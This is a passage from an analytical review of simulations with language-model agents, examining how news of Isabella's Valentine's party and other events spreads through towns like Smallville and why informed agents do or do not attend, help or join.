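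Three things weaken this comparison. The two simulations in each pair shared the whole of the 13th, when Isabella may already have told many people. The conversation totals cover all of the 14th, including the party itself, while the count of aware agents stops at 4:55 p.m. And in two of the three swine-flu runs, Isabella postponed the party and at least planned to tell customers, who would have learned about the party from news of its postponement. A second count of aware agents at the end of the 13th would show how much of the news spread after the conditions separated.

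### A simple cascade model

A cascade model replaces the agents' behavior with a single rule, which makes it easier to see how the spread of news depends on both who agents know and how often they pass the news on. In the simplest version, each agent who learns of the party gets one chance to tell each of its contacts and succeeds with probability p.

Suppose that Isabella, Maria and Klaus all know each other and that p is 0.5. Klaus hears directly from Isabella with probability 0.5. He can also hear through Maria if Isabella tells her and she tells him, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. He misses the news only if both routes fail, with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so he hears it with probability 0.625. The same is true of Maria, so on average 1.25 of the two friends hear about the party. With direct invitations alone, the average would be 1, so the relay adds 0.25.

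In a larger town, relays can matter far more. Suppose every agent has k contacts and these circles of contacts don't overlap. Isabella tells k × p agents on average. Each of them has k − 1 contacts besides the one who told it, and so tells (k − 1) × p more on average. If (k − 1) × p is below 1, each round of telling is on average smaller than the last and the news dies out, but if it is above 1, the rounds grow. The table shows the average number of agents who first hear the news in each round when p is 0.25.

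| Round | 4 contacts each | 6 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (told by Isabella) | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.93 |
| Total aware, including Isabella | 3.7 | 9.6 |

If each agent has four contacts, the number who know about the party never exceeds 5 on average. If each has six and is just as likely to tell each one, the average keeps growing until agents start telling people who already know, which happens quickly in a town of 25.

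More contacts can offset a lower probability of telling each one. An agent with 18 contacts who tells each of them with a probability of one in twelve still reaches 1.5 agents on average in the first round. A final count of 13 is therefore not enough to tell whether the agents in a town have few contacts and tell them readily, or have many and seldom mention the party.

### A cascade fitted to a language model's decisions

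One way round this problem is to measure separately whether agents pass the news on. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, did this for Smallville as part of a wider attempt to replace simulated agents with cheaper statistical models. Itkin asked a DeepSeek model to decide whether an agent tells an acquaintance about the party and whether an agent who has heard about it goes, then fitted a formula to each set of answers. In the first formula, the probability of telling rises with the strength of the tie between the two agents.

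After that, a laptop can run the two-day cascade through 25 stand-ins any number of times without calling the language model again. Itkin's whole study of eight published simulations cost a few dollars in model fees, whereas Park and colleagues spent thousands on theirs.

Itkin didn't have Smallville's actual relationship graph, so the cascade ran on assumed networks with different numbers of contacts.

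| Contacts per agent | Agents reached, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 7 |
| about 6 | 11.4 |
| 10 | about 19 |
| Everyone talks to everyone | 25 |

Itkin treats about 6 contacts as plausible and 6 to 8 as a realistic range. Across that range, the predictions for how many agents hear about the party fall on both sides of the original 13. The predicted attendance at 6 contacts is also close to the published figure. Itkin calls the match semi-quantitative and doesn't claim to have reproduced the exact number.

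The fitted rules are the same in every row, so the difference between 7 agents and 25 comes from who can talk to whom. This supports the idea that contact structure limits how far an invitation spreads, and counts against treating the town as one well-mixed crowd, in which everyone would have heard the news. Itkin considers the contrast between 7 and 25 agents the robust part of the result. The finding is modest, though, because if an agent can reach all 24 others, even a small probability of telling each one is enough for the whole town to hear.

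The match with Smallville is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues' density figures imply 4 acquaintances per agent at the start, and with 4 contacts Itkin's cascade reaches only about half as many agents as the 13 in the real run. By the end, agents had nearly 18 acquaintances each, which would presumably take the cascade beyond 19 agents. The real figure could lie between these results because the network was growing while the news travelled, but it could also be because acquaintances don't always talk, or because gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the original town, passes on news more or less often than DeepSeek's model. A cascade with 6 contacts per agent roughly reproduces the observed 13, although 6 is not a measured value.

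An average also doesn't account for who starts the news. If Isabella starts with nine acquaintances, as in Choi and colleagues' map, she has more than twice the average of four that Park and colleagues measured at the start of their run. News that starts with her should spread further than news that starts with an ordinary resident. Choi and colleagues published their map a year before Itkin's paper, and running Itkin's rules on it would be a more informative test than trying more assumed networks.

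Itkin's paper also refers to predictions registered in advance, including a file for Smallville. But Itkin says each set of predictions went into the project's repository together with its results, so the record can't show which came first.

### Whether one telling probability is enough

Neither the simple cascade nor Itkin's version allows for the possibility that agents with many contacts behave differently from agents with few. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, tested this in networks of 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a political post. A small, randomly chosen fraction of agents shared it first. Every other agent, run by the open-weight model mistral:7b, was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post and answered yes or no. An agent that declined was asked again whenever more of its contacts shared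 the post.

They also put the same question to single agents, 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers. An agent with 10 contacts, 2 of whom had shared the post, shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. An agent with 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared, did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The fraction of sharers is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

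These errors also affect predictions for the whole population. When Baumann and Starnini replaced the agents with an averaged response that ignored the number of contacts, the model predicted that three of the four posts would spread widely from too small a start. Predictions using the full set of measured responses closely matched the simulations with real language-model agents.

How far a post spread also depended on its message. An agent following three accounts, one of which had shared the post, had a 0.82 probability of passing on a statement that everybody should have the right to own a gun. The probability was at most 0.23 for each of the other three posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police. On the sparsest network, where agents had two contacts on average, the gun post spread from under 2 per cent of agents to about 73 per cent, while the reach of the others grew only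 gradually with the number of initial sharers.

The numbers don't apply to a Valentine's party. The prompt told these agents to maximise engagement and gave them a running count of sharers, whereas a Smallville resident usually hears from one neighbour at a time. Baumann and Starnini also counted only agents who shared the post. Their totals leave out agents who saw it and declined to share it, though for an invitation those agents would count as aware. Anyone modelling the town would still need to measure how agents with few acquaintances and agents with many pass on news before using a single formula for both.

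More contacts can even coincide with less spread. In *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025) planted four false rumours among agents running on GPT-4o-mini, including a claim that drinking three ales a day can heal cancer. They used three artificial networks of 100 agents and one network of 168 taken from Facebook data. At each of 500 steps, one agent read the posts visible to it, wrote a new one for its friends, and updated its belief in each rumour.

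The rumours spread most widely in a small-world network, where agents had 4 friends on average and up to half of the agents came to believe a rumour. They spread less widely in the Facebook network, where agents had nearly 20 friends. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents with many friends see posts from more varied sources, which makes a rumour less convincing, and that tight clusters of friends resist it together.

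This finding does weigh against Itkin's table, but the two studies measure different things. Hu and colleagues counted only the agents who believed a rumour, not those who read it and rejected it. Belief matters less for a party invitation, because few guests doubt that the party exists. The setup may also have favoured the smaller networks, because 500 posts come to 5 per agent in a network of 100 and only about 3 per agent in one of 168.

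Another result from the same study fits Smallville better. In a network where a few agents have very many friends, all four rumours spread widely when they began with the best-connected agents and those agents also posted most often. When the starting points and the posters were random, every rumour had only a limited effect. Isabella is closer to the first case, because she works at a counter and sees regular customers.

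### When the host tells nobody

In Park and colleagues' run, news of the party began to spread because Isabella, its host, talked about it. Other hosts have been less reliable. In *A Visualized Framework for Event Cooperation with Generative Agents*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2025) built on the Smallville architecture. They staged eight events, including a music jam session and a philosophy lecture, with three to six GPT-4o agents in each. In the basic version, the researchers gave every participant the details of the event. In the hard version, they told only the host, who had to invite the others.

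A second language model scored the agents' behaviour from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.44 in the basic version to 5.08 in the hard one. Scores for fulfilling one's role fell from 7.04 to 3.21, and those for being in the right place from 8.69 to 4.50. Agents met their ordinary daily requirements just as well as before (7.87 and 8.07), so the difficulty was specific to the event.

This is close to the comparison missing from the Smallville studies, because the same events take place with and without the need to spread the news. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to failures in invitation and participation. They don't report how many agents heard about each event, so we can't tell from the scores whether hosts invited nobody or guests heard and stayed away. Still, the host had at most five people to tell, so a shortage of contacts is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

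Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier study, give an example in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* in which the host was clearly at fault. They assigned Isabella to host a coffee tasting at her cafe at 3 p.m. on 14 February, and no other agent knew the details. She invited nobody. Another agent made up details of the event and passed them on, and no one came.

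The team then trained the language model on human choices. Eight software engineers had controlled some of the agents in 30 other events. At each step, they picked the best of three possible outputs or wrote their own, judging whether an output was feasible, fitted what the agent knew and advanced its goal. With the trained model, Isabella told people about the tasting, agents who had met her relayed the news, and most of the participants turned up.

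Gao and colleagues present this as an illustration, not statistical evidence, but it fits their broader measurements with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training, the share of time agents spent coordinating events rose from 8 to 36 per cent, and the share spent on misleading interactions fell from 8 to 2 per cent.

In Smallville, a goal of holding a party seemed almost enough to make a host invite people. In the failed tasting, a character with the same name and cafe had a very similar goal but invited no one until the researchers changed the model. The probability that an agent tells others therefore depends partly on the model's training, and a figure fitted to one model may not hold for another. The false rumour also shows why researchers who count aware agents should check what those agents have heard. A researcher who asked only whether agents had heard about a coffee tasting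 might have counted several who had the wrong details.

Better memory doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Gao and colleagues replaced only the component that rates how important each memory is, which affects whether an agent retrieves an invitation later. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's score for being in the right place barely changed, from 2.39 to 2.38, and its score for timing fell from 2.94 to 2.77. DeepSeek's model improved slightly on all five measures. The three smaller open-weight models improved on every measure when the team trained them on the full range of decisions, including when to talk and what to say.

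## From hearing of the party to turning up

Twelve agents besides Isabella heard about the party in the original Smallville run, and most of them didn't come. Hearing is only the first step towards uptake, which means doing what the invitation asks. The agent must also remember the invitation when it matters, want to go, put the party in its plan for the day and arrive while the party is on. Park and colleagues defined coordination similarly, as hearing about the event and then planning to be in the right place at the right time, and they counted the agents who came.

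A plan entry in Smallville has a place, a starting time and a duration, and the model can get any of them wrong. An agent with a correct plan can still miss the party, because the model rewrites the rest of the day whenever the agent reacts to something. In Tian and colleagues' version of the town, agents walk at a limited speed and react to what they meet on the way, so an agent can set out in good time and still arrive late.

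### Five guests out of twelve

Of Smallville's 24 possible guests, twelve heard about the party and five of those came, including Klaus and Maria. Park and colleagues then interviewed the other seven who had heard about it. Three cited conflicts, and four expressed interest but had not planned to come on the day.

| Stage | Agents | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Possible guests | 24 | |
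| Heard about the party | 12 | 50% |
| Came, or expressed interest when asked | 9 | 75% |
| Came | 5 | 56% |

By a rough estimate, better planning would have raised attendance nearly as much as telling the whole town. If all 24 possible guests had heard about the party and come at the same rate as the twelve who did hear, there would have been ten guests. If the news had spread no further but the four agents who were interested and stayed away had come, there would have been nine.

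The distinction between not wanting to go and not planning to go is less certain than the table suggests, because it rests on what the agents said in interviews. Each interview answer comes from a separate call to the model, which played no part in the agent's movements that day. Rajiv, the painter, said he was focusing on an upcoming show and didn't "really have time to make any plans for Valentine's Day". The model may have considered the party when planning his day and left it out because of the show. But it could also have written the same answer for a busy painter whose plan simply had no party in it. The log could show whether Rajiv's plans ever included the party, but Park and colleagues report only the interview.

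The four expressions of interest have a similar problem. The model's training made these agents agreeable, and an agreeable character asked about a neighbour's party will probably say it sounds nice. Some of the four may never have been closer to going than Rajiv was. The firm result is that seven agents heard about the party and did not go.

An agent can easily be interested in a party and still not plan to attend, because the summary the model uses to write the next day's agenda may omit the remark about it. The published design has no step that makes the agent check later which invitations it has accepted.

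To make agents less predictable, Yu and colleagues inserted randomly chosen memories into the prompt. In one case, Isabella's prompt included the observation that a toilet was idle, and she added cleaning it to her plan for the day, to get ready for her guests. If such a trivial memory can change an agent's plan, an agent can easily fail to act on an invitation that is missing from its prompt.

### What Tom knew

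The table has no row for remembering the party. The count of twelve includes only agents who recalled the party when interviewed after it was over, so any who heard about it and then forgot appear never to have heard. Tom Moreno's case shows that even a careful count would have trouble establishing which agents remembered.

When Park and colleagues interviewed Tom, he recalled that he was to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but he wasn't sure there was a party. The news was in his memory stream, so whether he counts as aware of the party depends on whether researchers check his memory or his answer. Uptake depends on whether either memory was in the prompt when the model wrote his plan for the 14th. The memory of the planned conversation gave him a reason to go, but his answer doesn't suggest that it included the time. Park and colleagues don't report whether he came.

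So an agent can recall the party when asked one question but not another, and a yes in an interview does not guarantee that it will retrieve the same memory when it plans its day. Choi and colleagues found that the original interview software, which retrieved a limited set of memories and summarised them, often left out critical information. They instead gave the model up to 1,000 unsummarised memories with each question. Tom would probably have answered correctly under this method. But the change affects only interviews. An agent going about its day still relies on a much smaller selection of memories, so researchers may now hear about invitations that the agent never acts on.

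### Attendance as a single decision

Itkin's statistical model of the town combines everything after hearing about the party into one step: each agent who has heard attends with a probability fitted to a DeepSeek model's answers. With about six contacts per agent, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 attended, compared with 13 and 5 in the original run.

About four in ten of the agents who heard about the party therefore came, both in Itkin's model and in Smallville. This agreement is evidence about the overall rate, but not about why agents stayed away. In Itkin's model, an agent stays away because DeepSeek answered no, whereas in Smallville, judging by the interviews, more than half of the absent agents would have said yes.

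The predicted number of guests also depends on how far the news spreads, which depends on the network Itkin had to assume. At the same attendance rate, four contacts per agent would give about three guests and ten would give seven or eight. The predicted attendance is therefore close to 5 partly because Itkin chose six contacts per agent.

### The same party with and without a flu scare

A single run can't show how much attendance varies. Yu and colleagues re-ran the simulation, but reported how many agents knew about the party and not how many came. Choi and colleagues measured both while testing the behavioural immune system, an idea from psychology that people avoid others when they notice signs of infection. Their experiment is useful for studying recruitment because it changes how attractive an invitation is after most of the inviting has happened.

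The two runs in each of the team's three pairs split at 11:59 p.m. on 13 February. In one run, every agent read the article about swine flu before the model wrote the agent's plans for the 14th, while in the other the agents read nothing. According to the article, a quarter of the people in hospital with the disease had needed intensive care, 7 per cent of those had died, and people without symptoms might be infectious. The team also continued the first pair's shared day a third time with the article about diabetes, which had nearly the same wording and the same figures.

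Besides the agents who knew about the party, the researchers counted everyone except Isabella who was in the cafe between 5 and 7 p.m.

| First day | Article | Aware of the party | In the cafe, 5–7 p.m. | What Isabella did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | None | 13 | 8 | Held the party |
| Run 1 | Diabetes | 13 | 7 | Held the party |
| Run 1 | Swine flu | 13 | 1 | Held the party |
| Run 2 | None | 12 | 6 | Held the party |
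| Run 2 | Swine flu | 8 | 2 | Postponed it |
| Run 3 | None | 13 | 8 | Held the party |
| Run 3 | Swine flu | 11 | 1 | Postponed it |

Without an article, an average of 12.67 agents knew about the party and 7.33 came. With the swine flu article, the averages were 10.67 and 1.33.

Choi and colleagues call the attendance without an article similar to the five guests in the 2023 study, but it is almost 50% higher, from about the same number of aware agents. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether newer agents are better at acting on invitations. Choi and colleagues used a newer language model, had it reason step by step before almost every decision, and used a probability instead of a yes-or-no choice to decide whether an agent starts a conversation. Their planning prompt also requires the exact date, time and place of anything scheduled, which is what a guest who was interested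 but had made no plan would need.

Choi and colleagues also forced the model to answer in a fixed format. Without this, they found, its answers often failed and the software fell back on preset actions such as visiting the park. If the same thing happened in the 2023 run, some agents may have missed the party for reasons unrelated to the invitation. Choi and colleagues also counted anyone who was in the cafe during those two hours, whatever the reason, while Park and colleagues counted agents who came after hearing about the party.

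### The regular guests

The guest lists from the three runs without an article overlap a great deal. Ayesha Khan, Giorgio Rossi, Klaus, Maria and Sam Moore came every time and account for 15 of the 22 attendances. Only 11 of the 24 possible guests attended any of the parties.

Knowing the host beforehand doesn't explain who came. In the relationship map that Choi and colleagues publish for the start of the 13th, Giorgio and Maria, among the guests, already know Isabella, but Ayesha, Klaus and Sam do not. Three of Isabella's nine acquaintances, Arthur Burton, Hailey Johnson and Tamara Taylor, didn't come. The paper gives the number of agents who knew about the party but not their names, so we can't tell whether these three had heard about it.

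Some characters are probably likelier to attend because of their descriptions or daily routines. Yu and colleagues found that after many repeated runs their agents stopped producing new kinds of activity and stayed close to their written profiles. In the three-person version of the town, Klaus and Maria usually have lunch at Isabella's cafe, so they meet her and she invites them. Agents who are often at the cafe may also be more likely to be counted as guests, whether or not they came for the party. But those who came to the parties in Choi and colleagues' runs stayed for 80 minutes on average, which is long for a coffee visit.

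### How much of the drop was due to awareness

The swine flu article cost the party six guests on average. Some of them may have stayed away because they hadn't heard about it. To estimate how many, the number of guests can be split into two factors:

guests = aware agents × share of aware agents who come

In the runs without an article, the share of aware agents who came was 7.33 / 12.67, or about 0.58. At that rate, there would have been 6.2 guests from the 10.67 aware agents in the flu runs. Lower awareness alone would therefore have reduced attendance by 1.2, out of a total drop of six. The other 4.8 is due to the fall in the share who came, from 0.58 to about 0.13. If the counts of aware agents include Isabella, leaving her out raises the 1.2 only to 1.3.

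Awareness accounts for between 4 and 19 per cent of the drop, depending on which factor is changed first. At the lower share, so few of the agents who know about the party attend that losing two aware agents would remove only 0.25 guests. The rest of the drop happened after the agents had heard about the party.

Choi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and go further. They interpret the low turnout as mainly the result of agents avoiding contact, and say that those who knew about the party explicitly chose not to attend. The turnout numbers cannot establish this, because in two of the three flu runs there was no party to attend.

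### A host who withdrew the invitation

In the second and third flu runs, Isabella postponed the party. Across the three pairs of runs, the cafe had 22 visitors without the article and 4 with it, and 11 of the 18 fewer visitors came from the two pairs in which she postponed. The cafe was empty on those evenings because she had postponed the party, so attendance doesn't show whether the guests still wanted to come.

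Of the few visitors on those evenings, only Sam came because of the invitation. In the second run, Latoya Williams and Klaus were at the cafe for other reasons. In the third, Sam came for the party, and Isabella told him when he arrived that she had postponed it. A host who cancels has to spread that news as well as the invitation, and it had not reached him.

Only the first pair separates the guests' behaviour from the host's decision. It is also the clearest result in the study. In all three continuations of that first day, 13 agents knew about the party, so the differences in attendance can't be due to how many had heard. Eight guests came when there was no article, seven when the article was about diabetes, and only one, Carmen Ortiz, when it was about swine flu. The first two guest lists are identical except that Klaus is missing from the second, which gives some idea of how much two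 continuations differ by chance.

The content of the article determined whether agents went to the party, at least in this one comparison. The swine flu prompt asked how the news might affect the character's social life and added that a few neighbours had seemed unwell lately, which a model might take as a hint to keep the character at home. But the diabetes article presumably came with the same instructions, and the agents who read it went to the party.

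Choi and colleagues interviewed the seven agents who had attended when there was no article but stayed away when there was one. All seven mentioned the epidemic or their health, and some had stayed away despite helping with the preparations that afternoon. Answers to a standard questionnaire also suggest that the agents still valued company but wanted to avoid disease. Across the three runs, their average score for wanting to avoid disease was 6.26 out of 7 with the article and 3.48 without it, while their score for wanting to belong to a group barely changed (6.10 with the article and 6.29 without).

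Agents who had read the article about the flu were staying in generally, rather than turning down Isabella's party in particular. On the day of the party, they spent an average of 30 minutes in public places such as the cafe, the park and the shops, compared with 113 minutes without the article. Time at the party accounts for only about a quarter of that gap.

Even the first pair doesn't test only the guests' choice, because in that flu run Isabella's plan for the day made the party depend on whether it was "confirmed safe". She intended to decide with Maria at three o'clock, so a guest who spoke to her before then could have concluded that the party was doubtful.

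The other two pairs provide some evidence for Choi and colleagues' reading. Every agent read the article and received a new plan at the same time, late on the 13th. Any guest who dropped the party from their plan that night had therefore decided against going before Isabella could tell anyone it was postponed. Of the 13 agents interviewed about these two runs, only four mentioned the postponement. The other nine gave other reasons, and several said they had intended to go but changed their minds because of the flu.

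But these interviews are unreliable. The attendance list for the second run puts Latoya in the cafe between 5 and 7, but she told the interviewer she had gone to a community meeting that evening. Klaus, who is on the same list, said he had wanted to focus on his research at home. Giorgio said he had stayed at home and "supported the event remotely if needed", although the town had no telephones. The overnight plans would be better evidence, because the software wrote them before anyone could have heard about the postponement. Counting the plans that still included the party would show how many guests had already dropped out when the host did.

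The three pairs support a narrower claim than the one Choi and colleagues make. Enough agents still heard about the party to fill a cafe, but recruitment failed after that. The guests no longer came in one run, and the host stopped asking them to come in the other two.

### Remembering to act

Unlike the agents in the flu runs, the four interested agents in the original Smallville had no recorded reason to stay at home. Psychologists study this kind of failure as a problem of prospective memory, which means remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides prospective memory into forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act on it and carrying it out, so an agent can retain an intention and still fail to act on it when the time comes.

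Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested eight newer language models on this. Each model lived through a simulated week of 80 steps, told in text. At every step it had to choose an everyday activity and decide whether any postponed task was now due, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening or booking an appointment once a slot opened. The menu also contained actions that were never due. The score combines two kinds of error:

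F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of due tasks that the model did on time, FP is the number of actions it took when they weren't due, and FN is the number of due tasks it missed. A model that does eight of ten due tasks on time and takes two actions at the wrong time scores 16 / 20, or 80 per cent.

With no special help, the eight models got an average of 60 per cent of the tasks right. In the best of the eight set-ups, where a model could switch on regular reminders to check its surroundings, the average was 65.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 reached 79.1. The tasks most like a party invitation were those the model heard about on one day and had to carry out on a later day. The models averaged no more than half right on these in any set-up, although the week included only seven such tasks. They did slightly worse on tasks that someone had since cancelled, moved or altered, getting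 47.2 per cent right at best, so an agent that hears about a postponement may still turn up at the old time.

Unlike the models in this test, a Smallville agent doesn't have to keep track of the time once the party is in its plan for the day, because the software works through the plan hour by hour. The difficult part is getting the invitation into the plan.

Planning also seems to be a weak point for the model itself. Gao and colleagues had people choose among three plans GPT-4o had written for an agent. People picked the model's own top choice 31 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Training a smaller model on people's choices of plans and other agent decisions raised the share of time its agents spent taking part in events from 2 to 13 per cent. Most of the improvement in the agents' scores came from imitating the options people preferred, which suggests that many failures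 start with a poor choice at a single step.

Another remedy is to record intentions outside the model. Liu and Gabriel tried a simple version, in which the models kept a written list of pending tasks in the prompt. The average score rose from 60 to 62.8 per cent, mainly because the models took fewer actions at the wrong time, but success with tasks from an earlier day fell from 45 to 38 per cent. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which ordinary program code stores each intention as a record and tracks whether it is still open. The model only makes limited judgements about the current situation. This design set a new best score on the same test, and small models using it did better than large ones had in the original set-ups.

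Smallville's software could have stored an invitation in the same way, with a date, time and place, and added it to the agent's morning plan even if the previous day's summary didn't mention it. Some of the four interested agents might then have come to the party. Rajiv would probably still have stayed away, since he said in his interview that he was focusing on his paintings.

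## Enlisting helpers and organising joint activities

Agents that Isabella enlists to help with her party have to do some of the work beforehand, while guests only have to turn up. Enlisting helpers can also spread the invitation further, because an agent decorating the cafe has a reason to tell others about the party.

To show that one agent enlisted another, researchers need a request, an answer and some sign that the work got done. Few published cases include all three.

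### Maria and the decorations

Isabella spent the afternoon of 13 February decorating Hobbs Cafe. When Maria Lopez, a close friend and frequent customer, came in, Isabella asked her to help, and Maria agreed. That night Maria invited Klaus to go to the party with her, and he accepted. Both were among the five guests the next day.

This is the only case of enlistment that Park and colleagues describe in detail. They report the request and Maria's agreement, but not whether she then hung anything up or for how long. They also don't report how many agents Isabella asked, so we can't tell whether anyone besides Maria was asked and didn't agree.

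Maria might have invited Klaus to the party even if she hadn't helped Isabella decorate. She had a crush on him, and as a regular at the cafe she would probably have heard about the party anyway. Rerunning the simulation from that afternoon, with Isabella decorating alone, would show whether Maria still invites him.

### Helping without attending

The flu experiment by Choi and colleagues suggests that an agent can help with a party and then skip it. In the one flu run where the party went ahead, Carmen Ortiz was the only guest. Three of the agents who stayed away, Giorgio, Maria and Sam, told the interviewer they had been involved in the preparations. If they were right, more agents helped prepare the party than came to it. Maria said she had worn a mask while helping that afternoon. Sam said he had helped with the setup, sanitised his hands and equipment, and spent the evening at home with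 his wife.

Interviews from the flu runs contain some clear errors, so the answers need other evidence to support them. Isabella's plan for that day provides a little, since it included a three o'clock meeting with Maria at the cafe.

Two of her three plans for the runs without an article also mention helpers. In the first, she was to set up with Sam and Klaus from three until five. In the second, Sam was to help from half past four. According to Choi and colleagues' relationship map, Isabella knew neither man on the morning of the 13th, so she had come to count on their help within a day. The plans don't show whether she asked or they offered.

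The first pair of runs can be compared more closely because the two runs were identical for the whole of the 13th. Sam and Klaus had therefore presumably agreed to help before the flu article affected either run. In the flu run, Sam said he still helped but skipped the party. Klaus said he had stayed at home to work on his research paper and didn't mention helping. The article seems to have led Klaus to drop both commitments, but Sam to drop only the party.

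There is no sign that helping makes an agent more likely to attend. Sam and Klaus came to all three parties held without an article, including the one where Isabella's plan named no helpers.

### A host who rarely refused

In Smallville, the guests also influenced the host. Isabella rarely turned down the other residents' ideas for the party, such as the Shakespeare reading and the networking event, and over time her stated interests moved towards theirs. She told Park and colleagues that she liked English literature and had been looking for ways to promote "creativity and innovation in my community".

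The architecture probably explains the shift. The software keeps rebuilding the summary of Isabella's character from her memories, so enough talk about Shakespeare can add an interest in literature to it. Park and colleagues don't report that the reading or the networking event took place, so the guests may have changed what Isabella said about herself without getting her to do anything.

Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the residents agreeable and their dialogue stiffly polite. Mei Lin, for example, often greeted her own husband formally and ended by telling him that it was good talking to him "as always". The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by running the town on a model without this training.

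The residents' seed descriptions may also have made them agreeable. A sample prompt in the Smallville paper describes Eddy Lin, a music student, as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable". The tutorial by Hu, Ren and colleagues lists the same three traits for Isabella. If the researchers gave many residents traits like these, the residents would have been obliging even with a less agreeable model.

The residents could still disagree. In one conversation, Tom Moreno tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam Moore and thinks Sam is out of touch with the community. Elsewhere, John Lin tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko Yamamoto have agreed to vote for Sam. Park and colleagues don't say whether the two examples come from the same run. If they do, either Tom went along with his friends in supporting a candidate he had rejected in private, or John was wrong about him.

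### What a yes is worth

If agents agree to almost anything, their agreement is weak evidence that anyone has recruited them well. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely, before Isabella asks, that Maria has a reason of her own to help and that she has none. After Maria says yes, the probability that she has a reason is:

P(reason | yes) = P(yes | reason) / (P(yes | reason) + P(yes | no reason))

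The table uses invented numbers to compare a selective agent with an agreeable one.

| Kind of agent | Says yes with a reason | Says yes without one | Probability of a reason after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Agreeable | 95% | 90% | 51% |

When an agreeable agent says yes, an observer learns almost nothing about what persuaded it. The agreement still matters for what happens next, since an agent that agrees for no good reason may decorate the cafe just as well as a close friend would. To show that friendship, a good argument or Isabella's charm made the difference, researchers would have to vary who asks and what they ask for, and include requests that the agent ought to refuse.

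A small experiment in *Project Sid* comes close to this. Ahn and colleagues gave a chef a limited supply of food to hand out among four hungry characters who felt differently about him. Over six repeats, he gave more to those he believed valued him most. His choices are more informative than Maria's agreement because food he gave to one character was unavailable to the others. But they don't show that agents are selective by default, since Ahn and colleagues had built a module to track how others feel.

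Agreement can also look realistic across a group even when its members' individual behaviour does not. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in a repeated game on a network, where players choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. It reports that the agents could reproduce the overall course of cooperation, but that their individual willingness to cooperate often varied less than people's or followed a different pattern. A simulated town could likewise produce a believable number of helpers but have no residents who never help.

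### Recruiting for a school club

In *Lyfe Agents*, Kaiya, Naim and colleagues (2023) gave recruiters something to compete for. The team worked mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several members, including Robert Yang, later worked on Project Sid. The Lyfe agents ran on GPT-3.5 in a three-dimensional Japanese town called SakuraMachi. Everyone nearby hears what an agent says, so a recruiter can address a whole group at once.

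In one scenario, eight students choose a school club. The researchers gave Lorenzo the goal of starting an anime club and Julian the goal of starting a soccer club. The other six had only preferences and relationships. After each of six runs, the researchers asked every student three times which club it would join if it had to choose, for a total of 18 answers per student.

| Student | What the researchers wrote in | Answers after the runs |
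|---|---|---|
| Lorenzo | Wants to start an anime club | Anime, 78% |
| Julian | Wants to start a soccer club | Soccer, 89% |
| Yi | Has a crush on Arjun, who likes anime | Anime, about 60% |
| Fatima | Likes music, is Yi's best friend | Anime, 56% |
| Aaliyah | Has no clear preference | Anime, 22% |

Kaiya and colleagues conclude that relationships strongly influence what agents choose. Their best example is Fatima, whose initial memories mentioned neither anime nor soccer, but who chose her best friend's anime club more often than not. Aaliyah, who also started out knowing nothing about either club, chose anime much less often.

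But the researchers didn't vary the friendships, and Fatima and Aaliyah differ in other ways. A run with Aaliyah as Yi's best friend would be a better test. There was also no run without the two founders, so we can't tell how much of the result came from their recruiting. Fatima and Aaliyah had never heard of the clubs before the simulation, so they could hardly have named them then, and any conversation about the clubs would have raised their scores from zero.

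Lorenzo's own answers suggest that these preferences were not very firm. Before the simulation he chose the anime club in only one of three interviews, although founding it was his goal. In the others he often wanted a "Sakuramachi club", apparently because of other cultural interests in his backstory. By the end he supported his own club much more reliably, so recruiting others may also strengthen an agent's own commitment. No club ever met. The students only said which one they would join, which is closer to accepting an invitation than to taking on work.

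### Asking for help and not getting it

Kaiya and colleagues also staged a request for help. Marta has a pain that runs from her left index finger to her right shoulder, and doesn't know what it is. Ravi, a doctor, knows the illness and treats it with tea made from the leaf of a rare plant. Aaliyah grows the plant but doesn't know that it heals anything. Marta can get the tea only if Ravi diagnoses her and Aaliyah learns that Marta needs a leaf.

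The team ran this seven times with only these three agents and interviewed Ravi and Aaliyah three times after each run. Ravi gave the right diagnosis in 6 of 21 interviews, across four runs. Aaliyah knew how she could help in 3 of 21, across two runs in which she and Ravi had talked about the plant's healing properties.

Helping Marta was difficult because each agent held one piece of the solution and had to pass it on, and the listener had to remember it and connect it with her illness. Such chains fail easily. If each of three steps succeeds two times in three, all three will succeed only about 30 per cent of the time. Nothing in Kaiya and colleagues' account suggests that anyone refused to help her.

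In another scenario, a murder investigation, the agents readily offered to help each other. In a sample conversation, Fatima and Richard keep praising each other's determination and promising to share anything they learn, but they share nothing new. The software has to end conversations like this by checking whether the messages have become repetitive. Neither agent helps the other in this exchange, so counting their offers would overstate how much they cooperated.

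### Dividing up a village's work

The villages in *Project Sid* provide better evidence about work but very little about requests. In the experiment on roles, Ahn and colleagues gave 30 agents the same personality and the shared goal of surviving and creating an efficient community. Each agent could change its own aim every few seconds in response to what the others were doing. Afterwards, GPT-4o assigned each agent a role based on five of its successive aims at a time.

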